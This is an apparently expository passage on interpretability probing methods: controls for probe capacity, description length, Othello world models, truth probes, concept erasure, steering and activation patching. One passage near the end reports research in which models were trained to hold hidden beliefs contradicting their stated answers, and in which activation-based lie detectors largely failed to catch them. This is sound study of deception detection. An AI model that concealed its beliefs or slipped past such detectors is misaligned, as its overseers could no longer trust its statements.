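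Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, with word vectors that ignore context. In principle, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech. In Tamil, however, the estimate of that information was lower for BERT by 3.5% of the total uncertainty about the tags, which they attribute to training on limited data. A real probe's result thus depends on how easily the probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept that "ease of extraction" is meaningful and call for a rigorous definition of it.

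Later work largely took up that reply. *Pareto Probing* (2020) agrees that a probe's performance alone tells us only about the sentence, and instead trades accuracy against the probe's complexity. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learned the task. They also show that the controls proposed by the two sides have the same error apart from irrelevant terms, and lead to very similar choices of probe in practice.

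Probes for competing hypotheses should measure how easily information can be extracted, because the rest of the network also has limited means of extracting it. Attention heads and MLPs both begin by multiplying the normalised residual stream by a matrix, so the next layer can pick up a linearly encoded answer in one step. This favours simple probes, though not strictly linear ones, since an MLP inside the model can also compute a non-linear function. But the network does this without the thousands of labelled answers used to train a probe.

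### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure ease of extraction in bits. They count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits this takes, but if the probe has to learn the labels by brute force, that learning adds bits to the total.

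In the online version of the method, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block, which has $m$ labels, without any prediction. This takes $\log_2 K$ bits per label if there are $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use its probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until every label has arrived. The total number of bits is

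$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j > m} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_j)}$$

Here $q_j(y_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all earlier blocks assigns to the true label of item $j$. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a version in which the probe updates after every label.

Suppose we have 800 prompts and yes/no labels for two hypotheses, A and B. The invented figures below show the probability that each probe assigns to the true label. We assume this probability is the same for every prompt in a block.

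| Prompts | Probe trained on | A: probability | A: bits | B: probability | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.8 | 32 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.9 | 30 | 0.6 | 147 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.8 | 129 |
| Total | | | 192 | | 476 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. After training on all 800 prompts, both probes might reach 97% accuracy on new ones, and we would call the hypotheses equally decodable based on accuracy alone. But the code lengths show that the probe for B needed many more examples to reach that accuracy.

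Voita and Titov applied online coding to Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, an MLP probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the online code was much longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits). When they repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was always shorter for the real tags.

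Description length doesn't settle every comparison between layers either. Encoding the real tags took 96 kilobits at ELMo's first layer and 115 at its second, so the first is better by this measure, but the second has higher selectivity. A probe may learn quickly at the first layer partly because it can tell words apart there, and code length doesn't separate that advantage from a better representation of grammar. A short code also doesn't mean that the model computed the label, since a letter that the user suggests in the prompt would have a very short code too.

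### When the probe is too weak: black and white in Othello

The best-known case of a probe being too weak involves a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that non-linear probes could recover the board state from the model's activations, while linear probes performed poorly. This suggested that the model represented the board non-linearly.

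In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels instead of the probe. When the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", a linear probe's accuracy stayed at about 75% through most of the eight-layer network, while a non-linear probe's reached 98.7%. When the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe's accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest point to 99.6% near the end.

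A disc's colour is the product of two yes/no variables, whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and whether that player is black. An MLP can do this multiplication itself, so its success with black and white is little evidence of the form in which the model stores the board. Labelling discs "mine" and "theirs" also made learning easier. Garg trained probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, and a non-linear probe for black and white reached 89%, while a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 99%.

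Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream to change the owner of a disc. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. In a one-layer network, by contrast, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a linear representation of the board that did not affect the choice of moves.

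The flat curve for black and white would be especially misleading in a study of layers, because it suggests that the network's representation of the board stops improving after about the first layer, when later layers are still completing it.

### When no probe finds the answer

Nadaf (2026) encountered both kinds of error in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a study of function vectors. A function vector is the difference between a model's average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task and its average activation on prompts without any. Adding one to the residual stream can make the model perform the task, such as naming a country's capital or an object's usual colour. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with seven to nine billion parameters, for 72 combinations in total.

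To test whether the answer was already decodable without the vector, Nadaf trained MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units. A probe succeeded on an item if the right token was among its ten most likely. For object colours, the probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on the six models. Control probes, trained on the same activations with the answers shuffled among the objects, scored between 0.88 and 0.99. The control matched or beat the real probe on every model, so the real probes' high scores don't show that the answer was decodable.

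There are few common colours, so a probe that always lists the ten most frequent will usually include the right one. This differs from the memorised word list in Hewitt and Liang's experiment because Nadaf held out a fifth of the objects, so memorising the training objects couldn't help. Counting how often the ten most common answers include the right one would have revealed the problem without a second probe.

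These scores call for some caution because the test sets are small. A fifth of 85 objects is 17, so a real score of 0.82 and a control score of 0.88 may differ by a single object. This result is enough to withdraw the claim that colours are decodable, but not to conclude that the real probe did worse than the control. Nadaf's minimum selectivity of 0.05 is also a lenient threshold, since one object changes the score by about 0.06.

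A shuffled control also can't detect a probe that learns the rule linking inputs to answers, because shuffling destroys that rule. In one Gemma-2 model, the logit lens found the first letter of a word only 8% of the time, while an MLP probe scored 0.91 and its control scored 0.35. Nadaf concludes that the model encodes the letter non-linearly. It is also possible that the activation identifies the word and the probe learned some spelling, which would carry over to new words.

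In ten of the 72 combinations, the function vector worked even though the logit lens could not decode the answer at any layer. The MLP probe decoded it in five of these. In the other five, no decoder worked, even though steering produced the right answer between 46% and 90% of the time. At first sight, this seems to be strong evidence that probes fail to detect information a model has.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the decoders read activations from runs without the vector, in which the model may not have computed the answer at all. Nadaf interprets the vector as an instruction that later layers carry out. The scoring also differs, since steering counts as successful if the right word appears anywhere in a few generated tokens, whereas the logit lens has to find the answer's first token. With steering, one Llama model named the right capital 88% of the time, but even in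 the steered runs the lens found the right token at most 8% of the time at any layer. The lens should have found more in a model that names the capital so often, so part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. These cases show that an intervention can succeed when a probe fails, but they don't show that a finished answer was hidden in the activations.

### What this means for two hypotheses

Suppose a model stores hypothesis A along one direction and hypothesis B as a product of two variables, like the colours in Othello. With invented accuracies on balanced yes/no labels, the same layer could then give any of these results:

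| Probes | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear for both | 88% | 54% |
| Linear for A, MLP for B | 88% | 93% |
| MLP for both | 90% | 93% |

The model is the same in every row, but our conclusion would depend on the probe. With linear probes, we can't detect B and would report that the layer holds only one hypothesis. With an MLP probe for B, B becomes the more decodable of the two, and a careless reader would call it the leading hypothesis.

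A weak probe can also make a hypothesis look overridden when the model still represents it. Suppose layers 1 to 15 store hypothesis B along a direction and later layers convert it into a product of features. A linear probe's accuracy on B will drop sharply after layer 15, even if the probe is refitted at every layer, because refitting helps when a hypothesis moves to a new direction but not when it stops being linear. Running an MLP probe with few hidden units alongside the linear one would show whether B was still there.

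Two probes of the same form can differ in strength because one has more training examples or labels that are easier to predict. Using the same regularization penalty for both can also favour one hypothesis. In linear regression, Emneby and colleagues' formula implies that the penalty shrinks the weight on a low-variance direction far more than the weight on a high-variance one. If hypothesis B lies along a low-variance direction, its probe's predictions will stay close to the average even when B is just as predictable as hypothesis A.

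We can remove the most obvious inequalities between the two hypotheses by giving each the same kind of probe, the same number of examples and its own control. We can then repeat the comparison over a range of capacities, from a heavily penalised linear probe to a small MLP. If the order of the two hypotheses changes with capacity, we can't use the probes to determine which one leads. For answer letters, a single frozen letter probe avoids this problem, because its weights for a letter don't depend on whether that letter is the correct or the suggested one. It may still miss both hypotheses if the model stores them in a form the probe can't read.

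## Spurious decodability: when a label can be read though no hypothesis was formed

A probe of suitable capacity can still decode a label spuriously, meaning that it would succeed whether or not the model had formed the hypothesis we want to track. In the worked example, the suggested-answer probe was right 98% of the time at the last layer. But the suggested letter is in the prompt, so the probe could reach 98% even if the suggestion had no influence on the model's answer.

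### The prompt states the rival answer

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied this problem by training a network to judge whether two strings, each beginning with a or b, began with the same letter. They inserted a c after the first letter in half of the strings, chosen at random. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe on the network's vector for a string could detect it well above chance. With smaller vectors, the probe did worse but the network did its task equally well. This suggests that networks keep irrelevant details when they have room for them.

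These were recurrent networks, and the probes had a hidden layer. A transformer is even less likely to lose a letter, because attention can copy it from the prompt at any layer.

We can run the frozen suggested-answer probe on prompts with Yao and colleagues' control sentence, which mentions B without endorsing it. A stricter version puts two sentences in the same prompt, in varying order, one saying that D is among the options and the other that the user thinks the answer is B. A probe that reliably picks B here must detect more than the presence of a letter.

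Even then, the activation may only record what the user thinks. To find out whether B is a candidate for the model's own answer, we can use the frozen answer-letter probe, which we trained on prompts without suggestions. We should also check that a bare mention of B doesn't raise the probe's score for B.

The model itself may have mentioned the label. Once it has written "so it must be Springfield", attention can carry the word to every later position, and a probe for Springfield will succeed there even if the model has since switched to another answer. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) avoids a similar problem when testing whether a model saw certain exam questions during training. It restricts the probe to activations from before the answer, because later ones could reveal how well the model does on the question, and the probe might then detect easy questions instead of familiar ones.

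### The label goes along with wording or topic

In the garden path sentences, we could train a parse probe at "bill" on fragments that allow only one reading, labelling "After the politician rejected the bill" as "object" and "After the politician arrived the bill" as "subject". The probe can classify every fragment correctly using only whether the verb takes an object. Given "signed", which works with or without an object, it may output something near 0.5. We would then report that the layer holds both readings, although the output only reflects the similarity of "signed" to both kinds of verb.

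Holding out some verbs doesn't solve this, because a probe that detects verbs needing an object will also work on new verbs. A better test keeps the ambiguous verb and marks the reading in another way, such as with a comma. In "After the politician signed, the bill", the comma forces the subject reading, so a probe that detects the parse should clearly favour "subject".

Differences in topic and style can reveal a label just as well as a verb can. Braun examined a popular dataset for detecting training texts, in which the texts a model has seen are older than the ones it hasn't. A classifier with no access to the model's computations separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy of about 0.86. When both groups came from the same corpus, one part used for training and the other held out, the classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.52, which is chance level. Any probe trained on the first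 dataset could therefore succeed without detecting anything about the model's memory.

Surface differences can also produce a curve that looks like an override. Braun took texts the models had not seen, split them into two groups by a surface feature, and trained probes to tell the groups apart at each layer. On the dataset with old and new texts, accuracy rose steeply to a peak in the middle of the network and then fell. The gap between the best and worst layers was 29.1 percentage points in one small Pythia model and 12.6 in another. We would expect the same shape if a hypothesis formed in the middle layers and then lost to a rival, but these groups differed only in their text.

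On the well-matched texts, the gap was 2.7 to 3.9 points. Braun reports a correlation of 0.87 between how easily the classifier separates the texts and how much the curve varies. That figure comes from six comparisons, four with well-matched texts and two without, so it mostly reflects the difference between the two groups.

Subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's can produce false positives. Braun tried this on simulated activations with no real effect to find. The false positive rate was 3% when the text classifier had 96 features and 99% when it had 1,200. The extra features made the text classifier less accurate on the same amount of data, so the probe seemed to beat it.

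Braun then estimated a separate correction for each layer from the texts themselves. On real models, this correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much between random splits as the statistic did by chance. Accounting for that variation raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

Matching the texts in advance is safer than correcting for their differences afterwards. The worked example does this by pairing every question with every suggested letter, so topic and difficulty can't predict the suggestion. We lose this protection if we sort the prompts by what the model did. A probe trained to separate prompts where the model followed the suggestion from prompts where it didn't may only detect hard questions.

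### The label goes along with token position

A token's position can predict its label when we probe many tokens of the same text. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed many tokens of written reasoning. They had a model reason step by step and saved the activation at every token it wrote. They then asked the same question with an instruction to answer immediately, and replaced the last activation of that prompt with one of the saved ones. They labeled the saved activation "recovering" if the model now gave the right answer, and "failed" otherwise.

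Labels like these could show that the right answer was available partway through a chain of reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Across 25 tasks, linear probes predicted them on held-out questions with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B. However, activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe that detected only a token's position in the chain would also beat chance.

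To measure how much of the probes' AUC comes from position alone, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among activations at the same position in different chains. This keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between the labels and the activations. New probes trained on the shuffled labels had a lower AUC than the real probes, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, so position alone gives an AUC of only about 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen. All 50 real probes did better than their shuffled counterparts, although the difference for Qwen on causal judgement questions was just 0.04.

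They also used a control closer to Hewitt and Liang's, which gives every activation at a given position the same random label. A probe can learn these labels only by decoding the position. The real probes outperformed this control by 0.22 and 0.20 on average, so the conclusion is the same.

The shuffle rules out position as an explanation but not question difficulty, because it also breaks the link between labels and questions. Take two chains of 100 tokens each, one for an easy question, where 60 activations recover the answer, and one for a hard question, where only 5 do. A probe that gives every activation in the easy chain the same high score and every activation in the hard one the same low score has an AUC of 0.81. That is close to the reported averages, but this probe doesn't distinguish the activations that contain a usable answer from the others in the same chain.

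We can check for this by computing the AUC within each question, where difficulty is constant. Position still varies within a question, so we should also run the shuffle.

### The information is there for another purpose

Ravichander and colleagues also studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then used a probe to distinguish past from present tense. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the network's training sentences had mixed tenses.

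Most of this information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the researchers started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy was about 63% with past-tense training and 64% with mixed tenses, so the task still contributed almost nothing. A probe score for the finished network is therefore weak evidence of what its last round of training required.

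Nearly any common association helps a language model predict some of its varied training text. Chicago may therefore be decodable at the end of a question about the capital of Illinois because the model associates it with "Illinois" in any context. We can test this by running the same frozen probe on a question such as "What is the state bird of Illinois?", for which no city is a plausible answer. If Chicago is just as decodable there, we have no evidence that it was a candidate for the capital.

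### A large network makes simple labels readable without training

A label can be linearly decodable from a network that has learned nothing. Each layer of an untrained network mixes its inputs using random weights and applies a non-linear function to the result. If there are thousands of these random mixtures and they are varied enough, training a linear probe can find a combination of them that approximates almost any smooth function of the input.

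Both candidate answers to "Which is larger, 47 or 52?" appear in the question, so an untrained network might pass on enough mixtures of the digits for the probe itself to learn the comparison. The control is to train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. Belinkov notes that several studies have done this and found that random features still carry a lot of information. This control is less useful for facts that aren't in the text, such as the capital of Illinois, since random weights contain no link between Illinois and Springfield.

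In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated scenes with people and animals in known places and used linear regression to decode 12 coordinates from DINOv3, a transformer trained on images. The average $R^2$ was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained copy. But both probes used the same fixed penalty, which constrains the untrained network's probe more because that network's features vary less. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained copy reached 0.66. A badly chosen penalty for the untrained baseline can therefore make a trained model look much better than it should.

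#### Reverse predictivity

Kutluozen and colleagues also measured how much of the activation the decoded factors account for. An ordinary probe predicts the factors $z$, here the coordinates, from the activation $f$. Reverse predictivity instead predicts the whole activation from the factors:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - Wz - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \mathbb{E}f \rVert^2}$$

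The matrix $W$ and constant $\mu$ are chosen to minimize the numerator. The reverse score is the share of the activation's variance that a linear function of the factors explains. If the activation has a total variance of 100 and a factor has its own direction with a variance of 1, an ordinary probe can decode the factor perfectly, but the reverse score is only 0.01.

They tested the measure in a simulation with two factors, both random numbers. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions scrambled the two numbers, and a small network learned to make them linearly readable again. They trained two versions with 1,024 outputs each, one with weight decay and one without.

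| Network | Ordinary probe, $R^2$ | Reverse, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |

The ordinary probe can't distinguish the three networks. In the first, almost everything in the activation is a linear function of the two factors. In the untrained one, most of the variance comes from something else, which doesn't affect the probe's output. Weight decay probably matters because reading a factor from a direction with little variance requires large weights. Penalising large weights favours encoding the factors in directions with more variance.

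A reverse score also has a ceiling, because 12 factors can't account for more variance than the 12 largest principal components do. For one set of scenes, the ceiling was 0.61 and DINOv3 scored 0.21, or 35% of the ceiling. The untrained copy reached 5% of its own ceiling.

#### What carries over to language models

All of these tests were on vision models, and Kutluozen and colleagues leave language models to future work. But the advice to compare a model with an untrained copy, and to choose a separate penalty for each, applies to any network. The mathematical point also applies to any network: one cannot infer from perfect decoding how much of an activation a hypothesis occupies.

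Reverse predictivity is less suitable for testing whether a language model has formed a particular hypothesis. The activation encodes the rest of the text's content as well as the one yes/no answer, so the answer's reverse score would be tiny even if the answer determined the output. The measure doesn't track decodability in vision models either. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest in the study, the ordinary score rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while the reverse score fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

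A reverse score can also fall without an override, when layers add other variance and leave the hypothesis unchanged. For example, if a hypothesis has a variance of 4 at every layer but the total variance grows from 40 at layer 10 to 400 at layer 30, the hypothesis's share falls from 10% to 1%.

### Truth probes under negation and on new topics

Most of these controls require us to guess what else the probe might be detecting. Testing a frozen probe on a different kind of material can expose a cue we hadn't thought of. Researchers have run many such tests on truth probes, which predict whether a statement is true. These probes matter here because they seem ideal for finding a correct answer that the model later drops.

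In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small MLP probes on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's activations for true and false statements about topics such as animals and cities. The probes were right 81–83% of the time on scientific facts, a topic missing from the probes' training data, but only 37–41% of the time on negated versions of such facts, like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to just 53–60%.

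A probe could detect other properties instead of truth, such as being true and containing no negation, or being true and commonly believed. All of them give nearly the same labels on a typical dataset of simple facts. The difference between truth and common belief matters especially for conflict items. If a user suggests a popular misconception, a probe for common beliefs will label it as true, and we might conclude that the model had lost the correct answer. The training and test data should therefore include popular falsehoods and little-known truths.

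Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that uses no truth labels. It trains a probe on pairs of statements and their negations, requiring only that the two probabilities be far apart and add up to about one. The probes met these conditions but were right only 50–57% of the time. At the last layer, they gave ordinary statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had mostly learned to detect "not". Two probe outputs that behave like the probabilities of rival hypotheses may therefore reflect any property that distinguishes the two statements in each pair.

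Later work suggests that the effect of negation depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* separates a direction that reverses under negation from one that stays stable. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the stable one dominated. *Truth is Universal*, from 2024, had used both directions in a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy, but its analysis came from layer 12, where the model may still be shifting from the reversing direction to the stable one.

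This doesn't fully explain the 2023 failures. Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, where negation should no longer have been a problem if LLaMA worked the same way. Their model was older and their probes were non-linear, and either difference could be the reason.

Probes can also fail when the topic or task changes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear classifiers for whether a model's answer is correct don't transfer between tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes for recovering activations transferred somewhat better, beating chance on 587 of 600 pairs of different tasks. But their average AUC between different types of reasoning was only 0.65 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, well below the scores within a task.

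As with transfer between layers, a frozen probe can fail on a new task even though the information is still there. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* includes statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, but one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Truth was decodable for both list lengths, but along different directions.

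*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a truth direction might exist. In a set of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were spread at random. A model can therefore predict text better by tracking whether the text so far has been true. The researchers trained a tiny transformer on artificial sequences in which falsehoods also tended to occur together. It first memorised the facts and only later began to separate true sequences from false ones.

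In that model, a probe at the subject of the second statement could detect whether the first statement had been false. Similarly, when a user suggests a wrong answer, a truth probe at "Answer:" might output "false" because of the user's suggestion, not because of any answer the model is evaluating. One control is to put an unrelated false statement in the prompt and check whether the probe's output changes in the same way.

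Ravfogel and colleagues also define truth in their artificial data as whatever the training text usually says about a subject. A direction learned under this definition would not separate a fact from a widespread error, a confusion that Levinstein and Herrmann list.

Lie detection is a harder test of transfer. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Activation-based detectors worked on models prompted to lie, especially the more capable ones, but their performance dropped sharply on the 13 trained models. A monitor that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison partly favours the monitor, because Cooney selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

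A probe trained on prompted lies may be detecting the instruction to lie. A related hypothesis, mentioned in a 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, is that detectors learn the wrong features from lies the model did not produce itself. If either is true, a high score on prompted lies would be poor evidence that the probe can find a belief the model holds but doesn't state.

### Controls and the mistakes they prevent

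| Control | False reading it excludes |
|---|---|
| Mention an answer without endorsing it | The model favours B, when the prompt merely contains a B |
| Probe only before the answer appears | The answer is still a candidate, when the model has already written it |
| Train a classifier on the text alone | The model computed the label, when wording or topic gives it away |
| Use the same questions with every suggestion | A rise and fall across layers is an override, when the groups of texts differ |
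| Shuffle labels among activations at the same position | The activation contains the answer, when the probe detects its place in the text |
| Compute AUC within each question | The probe finds the activations that hold the answer, when it detects easy questions |
| Ask something else about the same subject | Chicago is a candidate answer, when "Illinois" always brings it along |
| Probe an untrained copy with its own penalty | The model learned to represent the label, when random features are enough |
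| Measure reverse predictivity | The hypothesis dominates the activation, when the probe ignores most of the variance |
| Test on negations, new topics and popular errors | The probe detects truth, when it detects phrasing or common belief |
| Add an unrelated false statement | The model rejects its candidate answer, when the probe detects an earlier falsehood |

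## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

To test whether a model uses a hypothesis, we can remove the property that the probe decodes, change the property's value by moving the activation along the probe's direction, or replace the activation with one from another run. Each test needs controls, because almost any large enough change to an activation affects the output.

### Removing a property

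Suppose a probe with weights $w$ decodes a yes/no property from an activation $x$. To remove what this probe detects, we subtract the activation's component along $w$:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Now $w \cdot x' = 0$ for every input, so the probe always gives the same output, but another probe may still succeed. For example, if the average activations of the two classes differ by (2, 2) and the probe's weights are (2, 1), the projection leaves a difference of (−0.4, 0.8). Iterative nullspace projection therefore trains a new probe on the projected activations, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label.

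In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this method to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. In one version, BERT could see the word it had to output, and it was right 94% of the time. A probe on the last layer could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information lowered it to 62%. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal.

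Removing part-of-speech information meant deleting 264 directions, which could damage the model whatever those directions encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore tried deleting 264 random directions instead, and accuracy fell only to 90%. After removing the part-of-speech information, they also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully, so the missing labels were enough to explain the damage.

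These controls can fail when the method removes too much. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average and the average of all the others. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before they removed the grammatical relation between each word and the word it depends on. The table gives its accuracy afterwards.

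| Method | Projections | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

With iterative projection, removing 779 random directions did more damage than removing the real ones, so the result is no evidence that BERT uses the property. However, this control was bound to do at least as much damage as the real removal, because BERT's activations have only 768 numbers and 779 random directions almost certainly erase the whole activation. The other two methods remove far less, and their results suggest that BERT uses these relations.

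*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated projections with a single formula. The paper proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal, and LEACE does this with the smallest possible mean squared change. For a yes/no property, let $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ be the difference between the class averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the general formula reduces to

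$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

The fraction measures how far the activation lies towards class 1, with less weight on directions along which activations vary a lot. The formula subtracts $\delta$ times this fraction from the activation. On average, the fraction is exactly 1 larger for class 1 than for class 0, so the difference between the class averages falls from $\delta$ to zero.

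Making the class averages equal doesn't remove all information about the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes better than chance. For example, if one class has scores of 1, 1 and −2 and every score in the other class is 0, both averages are 0, but the AUC is 0.67. Non-linear information can also remain. When the label is whether two numbers match, the class averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing, and an MLP in the next layer can still compute the label.

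### Changing the value along a direction

Instead of removing a hypothesis, we can strengthen it by steering along a unit vector $v$:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The difficulty is choosing $\alpha$, because a large enough push can produce activations that the model never produces by itself. We can avoid an arbitrary choice by taking the value from a second run, the donor:

$$x' = x + (v \cdot x_{\text{donor}} - v \cdot x)\, v$$

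This swaps the component along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

For steering, the difference in means $\delta$ is often a more natural choice for $v$ than the probe's weights. A probe may put weight on a direction only to cancel noise, and moving the activation along that direction need not resemble any natural change in the property. The LEACE formula uses separate directions for measuring and editing. It measures the property along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ but edits the activation along $\delta$.

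Successful steering doesn't show that the model had formed the hypothesis at that layer. It can succeed where no probe finds the answer, and the edits to the Sudoku model worked even at layers before its representation of the board appeared.

### Patching between matched runs

Activation patching replaces a whole activation. We run the model on a base prompt and on a donor prompt, then run it on the base prompt again with one activation from the donor run. If $m$ is the score of the donor's answer minus the score of the base answer, the effect is

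$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{base}}}$$

With margins of −2 for the base run, 3 for the donor and 1 for the patched run, the effect is 3/5, or 60%. The two prompts should differ only in the hypothesis we want to test, so that nothing else can explain the effect.

Some patches can't fail because their effect is always 100%. If we replace the activations at every token position of a layer with those from the donor run, the later layers receive exactly what they received in that run. Replacing the last activation before the output also always has a 100% effect.

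Swapping one direction can have a larger effect than replacing the whole activation. In the three-number stream, a conflict item where the rival outweighs the early answer might have an activation of (2, −3, 0) and an output score of −1. A donor with both hypotheses reversed has an activation of (−2, 3, 0) and a score of 1, so replacing the whole activation raises the score by 2. Swapping only the second number gives (2, 3, 0) and raises the score by 6, because the first number stays at 2 instead of falling to −2, which would lower the score by 4.

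*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that the effects of replacing orthogonal parts of an activation add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of replacing the whole activation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. This often happens with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping along it changes the output. On film reviews, swapping along a DAS direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole activation. Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation rather than to maximise its own. They recommend comparing the effect of any trained direction with that of the whole activation.

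### A quotient that the output does not use

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, combined probes and patching on a task with a known textbook solution. They trained 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, where $D$ is the digit's position, counted from 0 on the right. The answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

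For example, 500 is 1313 in base 7. To find the digit at position 1, we divide 500 by $7^1$ to get 71.4, round down to 71, and take the remainder after division by 7, which is 1. The prompt gives $N$, then $B$, then $D$, so the activation at the token for $D$ can contain information about all three. Three models trained with different random seeds averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of $N$ and $B$ not seen in training.

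Linear regression probes suggested that the models follow the textbook steps. At the token for $D$, the probe for $B^D$ reached an $R^2$ of 1.00 after the first layer (layer 0), and the probes for the quotient $N/B^D$, rounded or not, reached 0.96 at layer 2. The final answer was easiest to decode at one of the two output positions in the last layer, where the probe's $R^2$ was 0.94.

Darade and Thorat compared these scores with two baselines. A linear regression on $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotient, so simple correlations with the input explain only part of the result. Untrained copies of the models did much better than the regression. At the token for $D$, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained copy's score for the quotient and a perfect score, so the untrained copies must have scored about 0.94 or more where the trained models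 scored 0.96.

The random data split may have helped the probes. The prompts used only ten different bases, so $B^D$ took only a few dozen values. Because the cross-validation split the prompts at random, nearly all of these values would appear in both the training and the test data. With 384 numbers per activation, a probe could have learned part of the table of $B^D$ values itself.

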